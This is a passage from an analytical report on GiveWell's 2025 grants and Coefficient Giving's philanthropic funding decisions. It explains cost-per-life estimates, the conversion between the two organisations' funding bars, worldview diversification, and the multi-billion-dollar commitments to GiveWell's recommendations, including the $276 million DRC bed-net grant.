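| Family planning | – | 2% ($9m) |
| Other health programmes and research | 9% ($36m) | 13% ($56m) |

GiveWell made more than twice as many grants as in 2024, and they were smaller on average. More than half were for less than $1 million, while the five largest accounted for over a third of the grant money. The largest was $62.6 million for bed nets in four Nigerian states. The other four were $24.8 million for vitamin A supplements in eight countries, $24.5 million for nets in Côte d'Ivoire, $19.1 million for New Incentives, the Top Charity that pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated, and $13.7 million for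 mobile vaccination teams run by PATH, a global health charity.

Much of the water money went to pilot projects. Several organisations, including UNICEF USA and the International Rescue Committee, received grants to test devices that automatically chlorinate water as it flows through a pipe. GiveWell is still unsure how many deaths clean water prevents, and it paid the Forecasting Research Institute about $200,000 to collect experts' predictions on the question.

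GiveWell also funded work that donors may not associate with it. It gave $10.2 million to add nutrients to wheat flour in India and $6.3 million for mobile family planning services. Another $14.3 million went towards giving the antibiotic azithromycin to whole populations instead of only to people who are ill. GiveWell also gave $6.5 million to a charity that helps governments build footbridges in Uganda and Rwanda, since being able to cross rivers all year may help people reach jobs and markets.

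GiveWell can investigate this range of programmes because it has hired many more researchers. It began more than 200 formal grant investigations in 2025, and by August 2026 it had 74 full-time researchers.

### Why the Top Charities received less

Funding for the Top Charities fell from $302 million to $125 million, or from 76 percent of funds directed to 29 percent. GiveWell attributes the drop to the charities' particular funding needs in 2025 and says its view of their programmes has not meaningfully changed.

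GiveWell's earlier grants support this explanation. According to its grants list, Malaria Consortium received $57 million in March 2024 to continue its seasonal malaria medicine program in Burkina Faso, Nigeria and Togo through 2026. In December 2024, Helen Keller Intl, which provides the vitamin A supplements, received over $21 million for work that mostly runs until June 2027. GiveWell counts multi-year grants in full when it commits the money, so committing the money early raised the 2024 total and left less to fund in 2025.

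The fall was also uneven. The Against Malaria Foundation dropped from $150 million to $55 million and Malaria Consortium's medicine programme from $87 million to $20 million, while New Incentives received $22 million, nearly double its 2024 amount. In 2026, GiveWell awarded the Against Malaria Foundation its largest grant to date, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. The grant is more than twice what all four Top Charities combined received in 2025.

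The 29 percent figure also overstates the move towards new kinds of programme. GiveWell counts nets as Top Charity funding only when the Against Malaria Foundation supplies them. The large Nigerian grant also pays for nets, but it went to Malaria Consortium, so GiveWell counts it among "other programs". If Malaria Consortium's nets counted as Top Charity funding in both years, the Top Charity share would have fallen from 80 percent to 44 percent, which is still a large change. Grants for other programmes would still have grown by about $160 million.

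Donors gave more to the Top Charities in 2025 than in 2024, so a loss of donor interest did not cause the shift. In 2024 they gave $117 million to the Top Charities Fund or to individual Top Charities, and GiveWell added flexible funds to bring the total to $302 million. In 2025 they gave $154 million in these two ways, more than the $125 million GiveWell directed to the four programmes. Some of the money was probably being held for grants in 2026.

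### Responding to the aid cuts

In early 2025 the US government ordered many foreign aid projects to stop work and froze payments to others, though some later resumed. GiveWell made 25 grants, worth about $53 million, to meet urgent needs that the cuts created. It had approved 23 of them, worth about $39 million, by November 2025.

Two-thirds of the $53 million went to malaria, 13 percent to malnutrition treatment and 11 percent to syphilis treatment. Some grants paid for programmes directly or bought medical supplies, and others paid for advice to governments. GiveWell also guaranteed funding for programmes whose expected payments might not arrive. A guarantee lets staff keep working, and GiveWell may not have to pay if the original funder does.

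Small grants could be important when time was short. In March and April 2025, GiveWell made six grants totalling about $2.4 million to cover short-term gaps in seasonal malaria medicine campaigns in six West and Central African countries. Health workers give out the medicine during the few months when infections peak, so a campaign that starts late can miss much of that period. In June, GiveWell gave $1.9 million to ALIMA, a medical charity, to continue basic health care and malnutrition treatment in two districts of northern Cameroon.

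GiveWell looked for gaps where its money would do the most good, rather than trying to replace lost aid in general, and accepted more uncertainty than usual to act in time. The $53 million is therefore a poor guide to the size of the cuts. It also understates their effect on GiveWell, which reports that they affected in some way most of its research and the programmes it funds.

### 86,000 lives

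GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives. Dividing $427 million by this number does not give the cost of saving a life, even though the result, just under $5,000, falls within the range that GiveWell publishes for its Top Charities.

The estimate of 86,000 covers only grants whose main aims include reducing deaths. The $427 million also pays for footbridges, research trials and iron supplements to reduce anaemia among more than 27 million children. Dividing the full $427 million by 86,000 therefore overstates the cost per life. If the grants in the estimate had cost $300 million, for example, the average would be about $3,500.

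The same problem is easier to see for 2024, because GiveWell (2025) based its estimate of 74,000 lives saved on only 17 of its 55 grants. Both estimates also seem to leave out charity-specific donations, which go to life-saving programmes but are not grants. Some of the excluded grants will probably prevent deaths too, even though they have other aims.

GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants were on average about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its bar for funding was generally 8 times the benchmark. Even if that average is correct, an extra donation would do only about half as much good per dollar if it paid for a programme just above the bar.

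GiveWell (2021), on a page it last updated in November 2025, gives these averages for grants to its Top Charities from 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Charity | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Vaccination incentives | New Incentives | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
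| Bed nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |

GiveWell weights these averages by the size of each grant and rounds the cost per life up to the nearest $500. It leaves out donations that it cannot match to a particular place and grants for which it made no estimate, such as those for monitoring surveys.

Saving a life costs thousands of dollars even when the treatment costs a few dollars, because most of the children who receive it would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2024) gives the example of a $3,000 donation to Malaria Consortium in Nigeria. One monthly course of medicine costs about $1.37 to deliver, so the donation pays for 2,189 courses. Children need 4.4 courses a season on average, so the donation covers 498 children under five.

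Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among these children and the older children around them, who also benefit because the medicine reduces transmission. About 70 percent of the deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season when the medicine gives protection. Studies suggest it prevents 46 percent of those, or 1.3 deaths. GiveWell then lowers the figure to 1.0 because it expects the donation to lead other funders to move some of their money elsewhere.

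Each step multiplies the one before, so an error in any of them changes the final cost in proportion. If the medicine prevented 35 percent of deaths instead of 46 percent, saving a life would cost about $3,900 instead of $3,000. The last step is especially hard to check because nobody can observe what other funders would have done.

The cost of saving a life also varies by place. In its 2024 grants for vitamin A, GiveWell estimated about $950 per life saved in Niger and over $17,000 in Côte d'Ivoire. A programme with a high cost per life saved can still score well on GiveWell's overall measure, which includes other benefits such as higher income later in life.

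GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. It finishes each estimate shortly before making a grant and does not update the estimate when its models change, although it now reviews some grants two or three years later. The figure of 86,000 lives is therefore a forecast, and much of the work it covers has yet to happen.

GiveWell (2019), in an October 2026 update, estimates that the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 will prevent over 430,000 deaths. It estimates that the $1.45 billion directed to its Top Charities alone through 2024 will prevent 340,000 deaths. These two figures cover the same programmes, so it makes more sense to divide one by the other, which gives about $4,300 per death prevented. But GiveWell did not estimate the effects of individual grants from before 2020. It assumes that a dollar directed from 2009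 to 2019 did as much good as the average dollar in 2021, and thinks this probably understates what the early donations achieved.

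## How the money is divided between causes

When Coefficient Giving's staff choose between a malaria grant and a housing grant, they estimate how much good each would do on a single scale and favour the higher number. They have no such scale for comparing malaria, farm animals and pandemics. The split between those causes depends on an approach called worldview diversification and on what Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz want to do with their money. GiveWell's choice is easier because all its grants aim to help people in poorer countries.

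This division doesn't match Coefficient Giving's two halves. Farm animal welfare belongs to the global health and wellbeing half, but there is no agreed way to place benefits to animals such as hens on the scale used for human programmes.

### Two units of good

Coefficient Giving compares the good a grant does with the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which was roughly US output per person when Open Philanthropy adopted the framework. A score of 1,000x means that each dollar spent does 1,000 times as much good as giving that person one dollar.

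A dollar matters more to a poor person, and the scale allows for this with a logarithmic model of income. As Open Philanthropy explained, a 1 percent raise counts the same for everyone, so the value of a dollar depends on who receives it:

value of $1 = $50,000 ÷ the recipient's yearly income

A dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000. Raising 100 people's incomes by 1 percent counts as $50,000 of value, whether they are rich or poor.

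According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), a health programme scores 1,000x if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. The scale therefore gives a healthy year a fixed value of $100,000, the same as a 1 percent raise for 200 people. To score 2,000x, a programme would have to save a year for $50.

*A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* (Plant, 2022) points out that in practice the framework compares just two outcomes, higher incomes and extra years of life. Staff have to convert everything else into one of these. Cheaper housing is fairly easy to convert into income, but it's much less clear how to convert grief or loneliness into either.

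GiveWell measures programmes against the cost of using cash to double the consumption of someone who consumes $2.15 worth of goods and services a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices. It estimates that a dollar buys about 0.003 of a doubling, so a full doubling costs roughly $330. GiveWell's current bar is six times this benchmark (6x), so a programme that just meets it does as much good as one doubling for about every $55 spent.

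The benchmark counts only what the recipients consume. It leaves out any deaths the cash prevents, any improvements in health, and any benefits to neighbours or local businesses. Until November 2025, GiveWell described its scores as multiples of "cash", meaning the unconditional transfers that the charity GiveDirectly makes to poor households. New research led GiveWell to conclude that these transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought (GiveDirectly, 2024). Keeping them as the standard would have cut every other programme's score by at least two-thirds. GiveWell instead redefined the benchmark to keep its value about the same, so that old and new scores remained comparable.

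GiveWell now estimates the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's cash programme at 3x to 4x. A programme that just clears GiveWell's 6x bar is therefore 1.5 to 2 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, not six times.

### Converting one scale into the other

Coefficient Giving equates 1,000x on its own scale with about 4.5x on GiveWell's, so GiveWell's bar of 6x is roughly 1,330x on Coefficient Giving's scale.

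The published parts of the conversion nearly reproduce this rate. Doubling an income adds 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, which Coefficient Giving would value at about $34,700 (0.69 × $50,000). GiveWell's benchmark achieves 0.003 doublings per dollar, which makes it worth about 104x. Coefficient Giving multiplies by 1.6 because the two organisations judge evidence differently, and by 1.19 because it cares somewhat more about health:

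104 × 1.6 × 1.19 ≈ 198

The gap between 198 and 222 is small enough to come from GiveWell's rounding of 0.003.

The health adjustment is a factor of about 1.19 (1 + 0.25 × 0.77), because Coefficient Giving puts 25 percent more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, and about 77 percent of the benefits from GiveWell's grants come through health.

The 1.6, which Coefficient Giving calls a "fudge factor", is harder to assess. In 2022 and again in 2025, staff at the two organisations scored samples of each other's grants. GiveWell's researchers discount evidence more heavily, but they also count more secondary benefits, such as the higher incomes of people who were healthier as children. On GiveWell's grants these differences nearly cancelled out, and Coefficient Giving's scores were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. On Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of them for policy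 or research projects with a low chance of success, its scores were 1.27 times as high as GiveWell's in 2022 and roughly three times as high in 2025. The researchers and grants differed between the two years, so nobody could say exactly why the gap had grown. Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and raised the factor from 1.18 to 1.6.

This change, together with a higher estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, raised the estimated cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's recommendations by 44 percent. Under the old conversion, GiveWell's 6x would equal only about 925x, slightly below Coefficient Giving's bar, and there would be no reason to move money towards GiveWell.

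Coefficient Giving accepts that the estimates have a substantial margin of error and shouldn't be taken literally. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons, because scores for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". A difference of a third between the two bars is weak evidence about which organisation's next grant would do more good. But the conversion does guard against Coefficient Giving's staff favouring their own grants. Coefficient Giving suspects they have a mild bias of this kind, and in December 2025 it deliberately gave GiveWell slightly more than the calculation suggested.

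### Why a gap between the bars moves money

Suppose Coefficient Giving's weakest grant scores 1,000x and GiveWell's weakest scores 1,330x. A million dollars buys about 10,000 healthy years at 1,000x and 13,300 at 1,330x, so moving a million dollars from Coefficient Giving's weakest grant to GiveWell would gain about 3,300 healthy years without any extra donations.

Each further million moved from Coefficient Giving's other grants to GiveWell's recommendations adds less good than the one before. GiveWell funds its best remaining programmes first, so the next million goes to something a little weaker. Coefficient Giving cuts its weakest grants first, so the next million has to come from better ones. Once an extra million would do equal good in either place, moving more no longer helps. Economists call this equalising marginal returns, and it was Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for raising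 its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion.

| | Coefficient Giving's bar | GiveWell's bar | GiveWell's bar on Coefficient Giving's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 2,000x | 8x | about 1,780x |
| Mid-2026 | about 1,000x | 6x | about 1,330x |

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's marginal grants looked slightly better than GiveWell's. But Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's weakest grants in 2026 to score around 9x, and considered the two margins roughly equal. It then halved its bar while GiveWell cut its bar by only a quarter, so GiveWell's marginal grants looked better. Coefficient Giving says that if this gap persists, it may raise its bar again or give GiveWell more.

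Funding for GiveWell is especially sensitive to such changes. Coefficient Giving thinks the value of GiveWell's opportunities declines slowly as funding grows, partly because GiveWell has many other funders and partly because the programmes it supports are easier to expand. It is easier to deliver nets or vaccines in another province than to double the amount of useful lobbying. When the bar falls, much more GiveWell work becomes worth funding, while a policy fund may have only a few more grants to make.

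A funder's bar falls as its budget grows. If a funder ranks every possible grant by cost-effectiveness and funds them from the top down until the money runs out, the bar is the score of the last grant. A bigger budget funds grants further down the list. GiveWell sets its bar in advance, at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. When GiveWell thought it would raise $1 billion in 2025, it expected a bar of 6x. After it came to expect less money from Open Philanthropy, it used 10x, a choice it called a "somewhat subjective judgment call". By mid-2026 it thought its grants for the year would probably approach or exceed $1 billion, and its bar had fallen to 6x.

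The lower bar accounts for a small part of GiveWell's growth so far. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that moving from 8x to 6x may add about $90 million in grants this year. Most of the programmes it funds score well above 8x. GiveWell also attributes the growth to a larger research team and a search for bigger grants.

Coefficient Giving's bar has moved more. In 2021, GiveWell's recommended charities still set the bar for the whole global health and wellbeing portfolio (Good Ventures, 2021). Open Philanthropy reports that the bar was 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022 and slightly over 2,000x about a year later, after its donors' assets fell. It is now 1,000x, roughly what it was in July 2022.

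A reader of Open Philanthropy's 2023 announcement asked why the new bar was slightly over 2,000x rather than, say, 1,800x or 2,200x, and whether staff could share the analysis. The later announcements explain why the bar moved, but not how staff arrived at a particular number.

Coefficient Giving lowered the bar in July 2026 mainly because of the funding it expects later, but AI was a secondary reason. If advanced AI arrives safely, it could make the world so much richer that far fewer people need this kind of help, and money saved for later would come too late. Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, disagree about how soon that might happen.

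Cash transfers set a rough lower limit on both bars, because hundreds of millions of people are poor enough to benefit from them and no philanthropist is likely to run out of recipients. GiveDirectly's programme scores 3x to 4x on GiveWell's scale, which would be about 670x to 890x on Coefficient Giving's, or somewhat less if most of the benefit comes as income instead of health. Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000x is already close to the level where cash transfers would do about as much good as its weakest grant.

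A bar also helps staff compare existing proposals, but not decide how much time to spend creating better ones. In his 2026 letter, Berger observes that many of the organisation's best grants were far above the bar, but were possible only because somebody had first recruited a founder or helped to start the charity. With almost every fund's budget growing, he wants staff to spend more time creating such opportunities and less time assessing grants close to the bar.

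### Why hens and children need different budgets

The bar for human programmes depends on how much money they get, and the common scale can't be used to set that amount. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, made the original case for dividing the money without a common scale. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It may combine moral values, guesses about facts and opinions on how to handle uncertainty.

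Karnofsky illustrated the difficulty with hens. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that were 25 percent better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. GiveWell estimated that bed nets provided one year of human life for about $100. Someone who values a hen's year and a human's year equally should therefore find the hen campaigns 10,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much should still find them 100 times as cost-effective, and someone who thinks hens don't matter should give the campaigns nothing. The two causes are about equally cost-effective only within a narrow range of moral weights, and more research on nets or cages would not show which weight a donor should use.

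Karnofsky took seriously the case for picking one cause and staying with it. An investor diversifies because losing everything would be a disaster, but a charity that makes a wrong bet doesn't go bankrupt. On this argument, a donor who wants to do the most good on average should accept a high risk of achieving nothing. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1 percent chance that it is right would justify favouring it.

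His main answer was that a large funder runs out of good opportunities in any one field. For causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $100 million and ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, so that $10 million does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in any other. Putting all $100 million into the best one would only double its 5 units to 10, while spreading the money evenly would achieve 5 + 9 = 14.

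The even split does better only while the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others, and even then it isn't the best split. If returns diminish at the same rate at every scale, the ideal is to give the best worldview 10/19 of the money, or about 53 percent, and each of the others about 5 percent, which achieves nearly 16 units. Diminishing returns therefore justify diversification, but in particular shares, which a funder can calculate only if it can say how much better one worldview is than another. Karnofsky doubted that such comparisons always made sense.

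He therefore gave a second argument that doesn't depend on them. Suppose people with irreconcilable values must agree on rules before learning which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever has far more money than the others should put some of it into everyone's causes, up to the point where returns drop sharply. The rich person would lose perhaps half of what their own cause could have achieved, but everyone else would gain enormously. A funder with billions that sympathises with several of these people could act as though it had made the agreement.

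Working in many fields also has more modest, practical benefits. It keeps trained staff available in case the organisation changes its mind, and makes the organisation useful to donors with different values. It also makes failure easier to detect, because a funder with ten long-shot causes should expect at least one success, while a funder with only one may never learn whether its judgement is any good. None of this applies to a person giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, who Karnofsky thought should not diversify in this way.

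### From rough shares to no formula

In 2016 Karnofsky had no worked-out method for setting the shares. By 2018 he had a tentative one, which divided the money into "buckets", each with its own worldview and its own criteria for making grants or saving money for later. One bucket might aim to improve the long-run future and another to help people alive now. A bucket's size would depend on how plausible its worldview seemed and how much would be at stake if it were right. Staff could also imagine the worldviews as people and ask what bargains they would strike. For example, the long-term bucket might get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be higher than expected, in return for getting less if it turned out to be low.

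Karnofsky thought it likely that more than half of the money would go to improving the long-term prospects of civilisation, mostly by reducing catastrophic risks. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year, partly to keep expertise in the organisation. About 10 percent would go to "straightforward charity", which meant GiveWell's recommendations for the time being. Karnofsky and the rest of the board felt that spending nothing on clear, proven ways of helping the poor would be a bad sign about their values or judgement, though they couldn't agree on exactly why.

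These expectations fit some of what happened later. Catastrophic risks probably received between 46 and 60 percent of the 2025 budget. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10 percent of its 2026 giving. The increase to $1 billion has since raised that share, because $1 billion would be 10 percent only if Coefficient Giving gave away $10 billion in the year.

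The current official explainer, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view that extends moral concern beyond humans. In 2018, science was mainly a practical addition to the worldviews. Karnofsky's argument began with expected value, and he was unsure how much sense it made to compare worldviews at all, whereas Coefficient Giving now finds the moral argument most compelling. It thinks some worldviews may disagree about what kind of thing matters, and that no neutral unit, such as the value of saving one human life, can settle the disagreement.

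Open Philanthropy therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, though it says it has no precise formula for the split. It calls incommensurability controversial and accepts that this policy will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

This is in tension with Berger's letter, which says that an extra dollar should ideally do about as much good in any of the organisation's funds. That can't be a working rule across worldviews, because without a common unit nobody can check whether a dollar for hens does as much good as a dollar for pandemic preparedness. Berger does add that the organisation has equalised returns "within and sometimes across" cause areas, so he isn't claiming that it always does so across them.

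### Can fixed shares be wrong on every view?

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year can end up with less of everything it values. This criticism does not require knowing what a hen is worth.

Suppose a funder sets aside equal sums each year for human health and for animals. In the first year, the last million dollars for health would save 10,000 human years, and the last million for animals would improve 200,000 hen-years. In the second year, good health grants are scarcer and good animal grants more plentiful, so the last million would save 5,000 human years or improve 600,000 hen-years. If the funder moved a million dollars from animals to health in the first year and a million from health to animals in the second, health would gain a net 5,000 human years and animals a net 400,000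 hen-years. Both causes would do better however much one values hens, so the funder can't justify splitting the money equally every year by saying that the two goods can't be compared.

One remedy is to allow trades between the buckets, much as Karnofsky suggested in 2018. Sempere accepts that this would work but considers it a hack, because the exchange rate would depend on which side bargained better. He suspects that a funder would serve its own preferences better by asking directly how much it values each outcome.

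In this example, each bucket could make the same gain without trading if the health bucket brought a million dollars forward from the second year and the animal bucket held a million back from the first. Good Ventures can move money between years because it spends from a large pool of assets and doesn't have to use a fixed sum each year. The 2018 plan also let each bucket save money when grants were weak. Sempere's argument is therefore strongest against rigid annual budgets, and he says that Open Philanthropy's system was probably more sophisticated and that he had little insight into how it worked.

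His broader complaint, that the shares rest on no consistent set of values, is harder to answer. Every budget implies an exchange rate between the benefits it funds, even if the funder never states one. On Karnofsky's 2016 figures, a donor who sees no reason to move the next dollar between helping hens and buying bed nets is treating 10,000 hen-years as worth one human year. If the donor would reject that rate when asked, the budget is wrong by the donor's own values, and leaving the rate unstated makes the mistake harder to notice.

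Sempere wants funders to estimate the relative value of work in different causes and then equalise marginal returns across all of them. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is very little for a foundation with a fortune of that size. But he considers the tools advanced for global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. A precise-looking estimate of the relative value of bed nets and AI safety would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever built the model. These weaknesses probably make the research worth funding, but they are also a reason not to let its first results determine a billion-dollar budget.

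Another reply, *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, simulates a donor who is uncertain how valuable each cause is, and compares several rules for dividing the money with the split that would do the most good. Giving each cause money in proportion to the donor's best guess of its value came closest on average. That supports spreading money across causes even for a donor who only wants to maximise expected good. But the donor has to estimate every cause's value on one scale, so a funder who thinks no such scale exists can't use the rule.

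Uncertainty and diminishing returns are good reasons for Coefficient Giving to fund several worldviews, but they don't show that giving 50 percent to catastrophic risks is better than giving 30 or 70 percent. Coefficient Giving sets the shares using its own judgement of how credible each worldview is, which outsiders can't check.

### Who decides the shares

Under the 2018 plan, staff would each write down a preferred split, discuss their differences and summarise them for the funders of Good Ventures, who would make the final decision. Coefficient Giving has since published its bar for human programmes and its reasons for changing it. The explainer doesn't give percentages for the four worldviews, and Berger's letter mentions "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds" but doesn't describe how they were made.

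The division within global health and wellbeing is no clearer. A reader of Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, who thought animals should receive far more money, complained that the organisation discussed the split between its two halves but again did not mention the split between people and animals. Outsiders cannot infer this split from changes in the 1,000x bar, because the bar applies only to the human side.

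The organisation's leaders don't fully agree on where worldview diversification applies. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest form of it and would support them even if they were slightly less cost-effective than riskier work. Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for any advantages they have.

The donors' wishes can outweigh such differences. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the latest increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster, and gives no new estimate of either bar. Unless other budgets grow at the same rate, a commitment of that size raises global health's share of the money, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving has changed their mind about which worldview is most credible.

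## Global health: from $175 million to $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations

At the start of 2026, Coefficient Giving had promised $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for that year. By the end of November, it had promised them $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. This total is roughly four times everything it had previously committed to them. It averages $1.5 billion a year, up from $100 million a year from 2023 through 2025.

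| Announced | Period | New money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2023–2025 | $300m |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $175m |
| July 2026 | 2026 | $825m, bringing the year to $1,000m |
| November 2026 | 2027, for GiveWell's core grantmaking | $1,500m |
| November 2026 | 2027–2028, for malaria | $2,000m |

Coefficient Giving's board approved the $175 million on 8 December 2025, according to GiveWell. One reason was that GiveWell had attracted less money than it had hoped, which left better grants unfunded. In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast for 2024 was $421 million from donors other than Coefficient Giving, but they gave $307 million. Coefficient Giving made no legally binding promise beyond 2026 because it wanted to keep comparing GiveWell's recommendations with its other work.

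Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion, which it called "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". By September it was describing a speed-up that covered both 2026 and 2027, and in November Reid announced the other $3.5 billion. If Coefficient Giving divides the malaria money evenly between 2027 and 2028, GiveWell's recommendations will get $2.5 billion in 2027. There is no core commitment for 2028 yet, so they would get $1 billion that year, and the surge may still turn out to be temporary.

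### The case for spending sooner

In July, Coefficient Giving argued mainly that much more money for global health is coming from Good Ventures and other donors. If so, the best programmes will be easier to fund in a few years than they are now, so a donor who can spend today should do so. Coefficient Giving calls this smoothing.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that in any year the first $1 billion for global health saves lives at $4,000 each, the second at $6,000 and the third at $8,000. Suppose also that Good Ventures plans to spend $1 billion this year and $1 billion next year, when other donors will add $2 billion. If Good Ventures instead spends both billions this year, the second will save about 167,000 lives. It would have saved only 125,000 next year, as the third billion spent.

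If the other donors never appear, the billion that Good Ventures brought forward would have been the only money available next year, when it would have saved 250,000 lives. Spending early gains about 42,000 lives if the others give and loses about 83,000 if they don't, so on these numbers it makes sense only if they are at least two-thirds likely to give. Different costs would change the threshold, but the decision would still depend on donations that nobody has yet received.

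Coefficient Giving said in July that it was "quite possible" the expected money would never come, since much of it depends on volatile assets, probably including new fortunes from AI companies. If the assets' value, the share their owners soon give away, and the part of that share for global health and wellbeing were each half the expected level, an eighth of the expected money would be available.

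The second argument is that charities need time to grow. If the larger sums arrive in 2029, charities that began growing in 2026 will be better able to use them. But growing early also makes a wrong forecast more harmful, because an organisation that has doubled its staff and then loses its funding may have to abandon people who rely on it.

In July, the reasons were, in order of importance, the money expected from other donors, faster progress in AI, and Tuna and Moskovitz's long-standing preference for spending faster. Reid does not list AI among the reasons for the November commitments. Instead, Reid named the couple's preference as the main reason, and gave the expected money and the charities' need to grow as reasons for thinking that preference sensible. The change in the main reason makes the plan somewhat less dependent on the forecast of other donors' giving, since the couple may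 well want to spend faster even if those donors give less than expected.

Coefficient Giving's main reason for sending so much of the extra money through GiveWell was the gap between the two funding bars, but convenience mattered too. Handing a large sum to an evaluator it trusts takes little of its own staff's time, and it can tell sooner whether the programmes GiveWell recommends are working than it can with research or lobbying.

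### How much of it has become grants

By 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell-recommended grants that year, worth about $373.4 million, or 37 percent of its $1 billion commitment for 2026. The share used was probably lower, because the largest grant drew only partly on the 2026 allocation. At least $627 million of the commitment therefore remained to be granted.

Two of the 30 grants seem to account for nearly three-quarters of the money. Coefficient Giving paid $212 million towards bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $62.6 million for nets in four Nigerian states. The other 28 would average about $3.5 million each.

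GiveWell counts the Nigerian grant in its 2025 metrics year, but Coefficient Giving lists it among its 2026 grants. If Coefficient Giving's 2025 total excludes the grant, the overlap between the two organisations' 2025 figures is up to $63 million smaller than it appears from GiveWell's accounts, and their combined giving that year was closer to $1.36 billion.

The gap between promises and grants also affects any estimate of how important GiveWell has become to Coefficient Giving. The original $175 million, at a little over 10 percent of expected giving in 2026, left about $1,425 million for everything else. If only the GiveWell commitment changed, its share would be:

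$1,000 million ÷ ($1,425 million + $1,000 million) = 41 percent

or about 40 percent, given how rough the inputs are.

This is only an illustration, because the other budgets did change. Coefficient Giving said in September that it was expanding its whole global health and wellbeing portfolio, and it was on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026. If spending on all its other causes doubled, GiveWell's share would be 26 percent. If we counted the $373.4 million in grants instead of the $1 billion promise, GiveWell's share would be 21 percent even with the other budgets unchanged, though December's grants will raise that figure.

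### Nets for the DRC

The largest grant either funder has made is $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the DRC. GiveWell approved it in May 2026 and announced it in August. GiveWell's previous record was $96.3 million, spread over four countries. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, $212.2 million came from Coefficient Giving, $57.9 million came from donations to the Top Charities Fund, and $5.8 million was left over from earlier.

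About 11 percent of the world's malaria deaths occur in the DRC. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools money from governments and other donors, is the biggest international funder of malaria programmes, but it gives no country more than 10 percent of its malaria allocation. GiveWell estimated that, without the new grant, about 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces would have had no mass net campaign between 2027 and 2029.

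In its press release, Coefficient Giving (2026) instead wrote that 10 provinces would have gone without. GiveWell's figure is probably right, because it matches the Against Malaria Foundation's own assessment, and 10 is the number of provinces that other funders would have covered.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) budgets about $180 million for around 80 million nets, enough to cover all 26 provinces. About $35 million more pays the foundation to manage distribution in about eight provinces, and $9 million pays for surveys to check whether people received the nets and hung them up. Up to $54 million is for a second round in five provinces with especially high malaria rates.

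The grant includes a second round because nets in the DRC wear out quickly. Just after a campaign, more than 80 percent of infants sleep under a net. GiveWell found that this falls to around 50 percent after two years and estimates that it falls to about 20 percent after three. The government aims to replace nets every 30 months, and the grant would shorten this to 24 months in the five provinces if the national malaria programme and its partners agree.

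The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million to buy and deliver fewer nets. GiveWell now expects it to spend the same sum mostly on delivering the nets that the Against Malaria Foundation buys. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the Global Fund, and the grant costs about $6 per additional net, compared with $3 for each net it pays for. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100.

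GiveWell also tested whether earlier net campaigns in the DRC had saved lives. Campaigns reach provinces at different times, so its researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before it in the same province. In rural areas with a lot of malaria, mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower among children born in the year after a campaign, a 16 percent reduction. GiveWell's model had predicted a reduction of at most about 14 percent.

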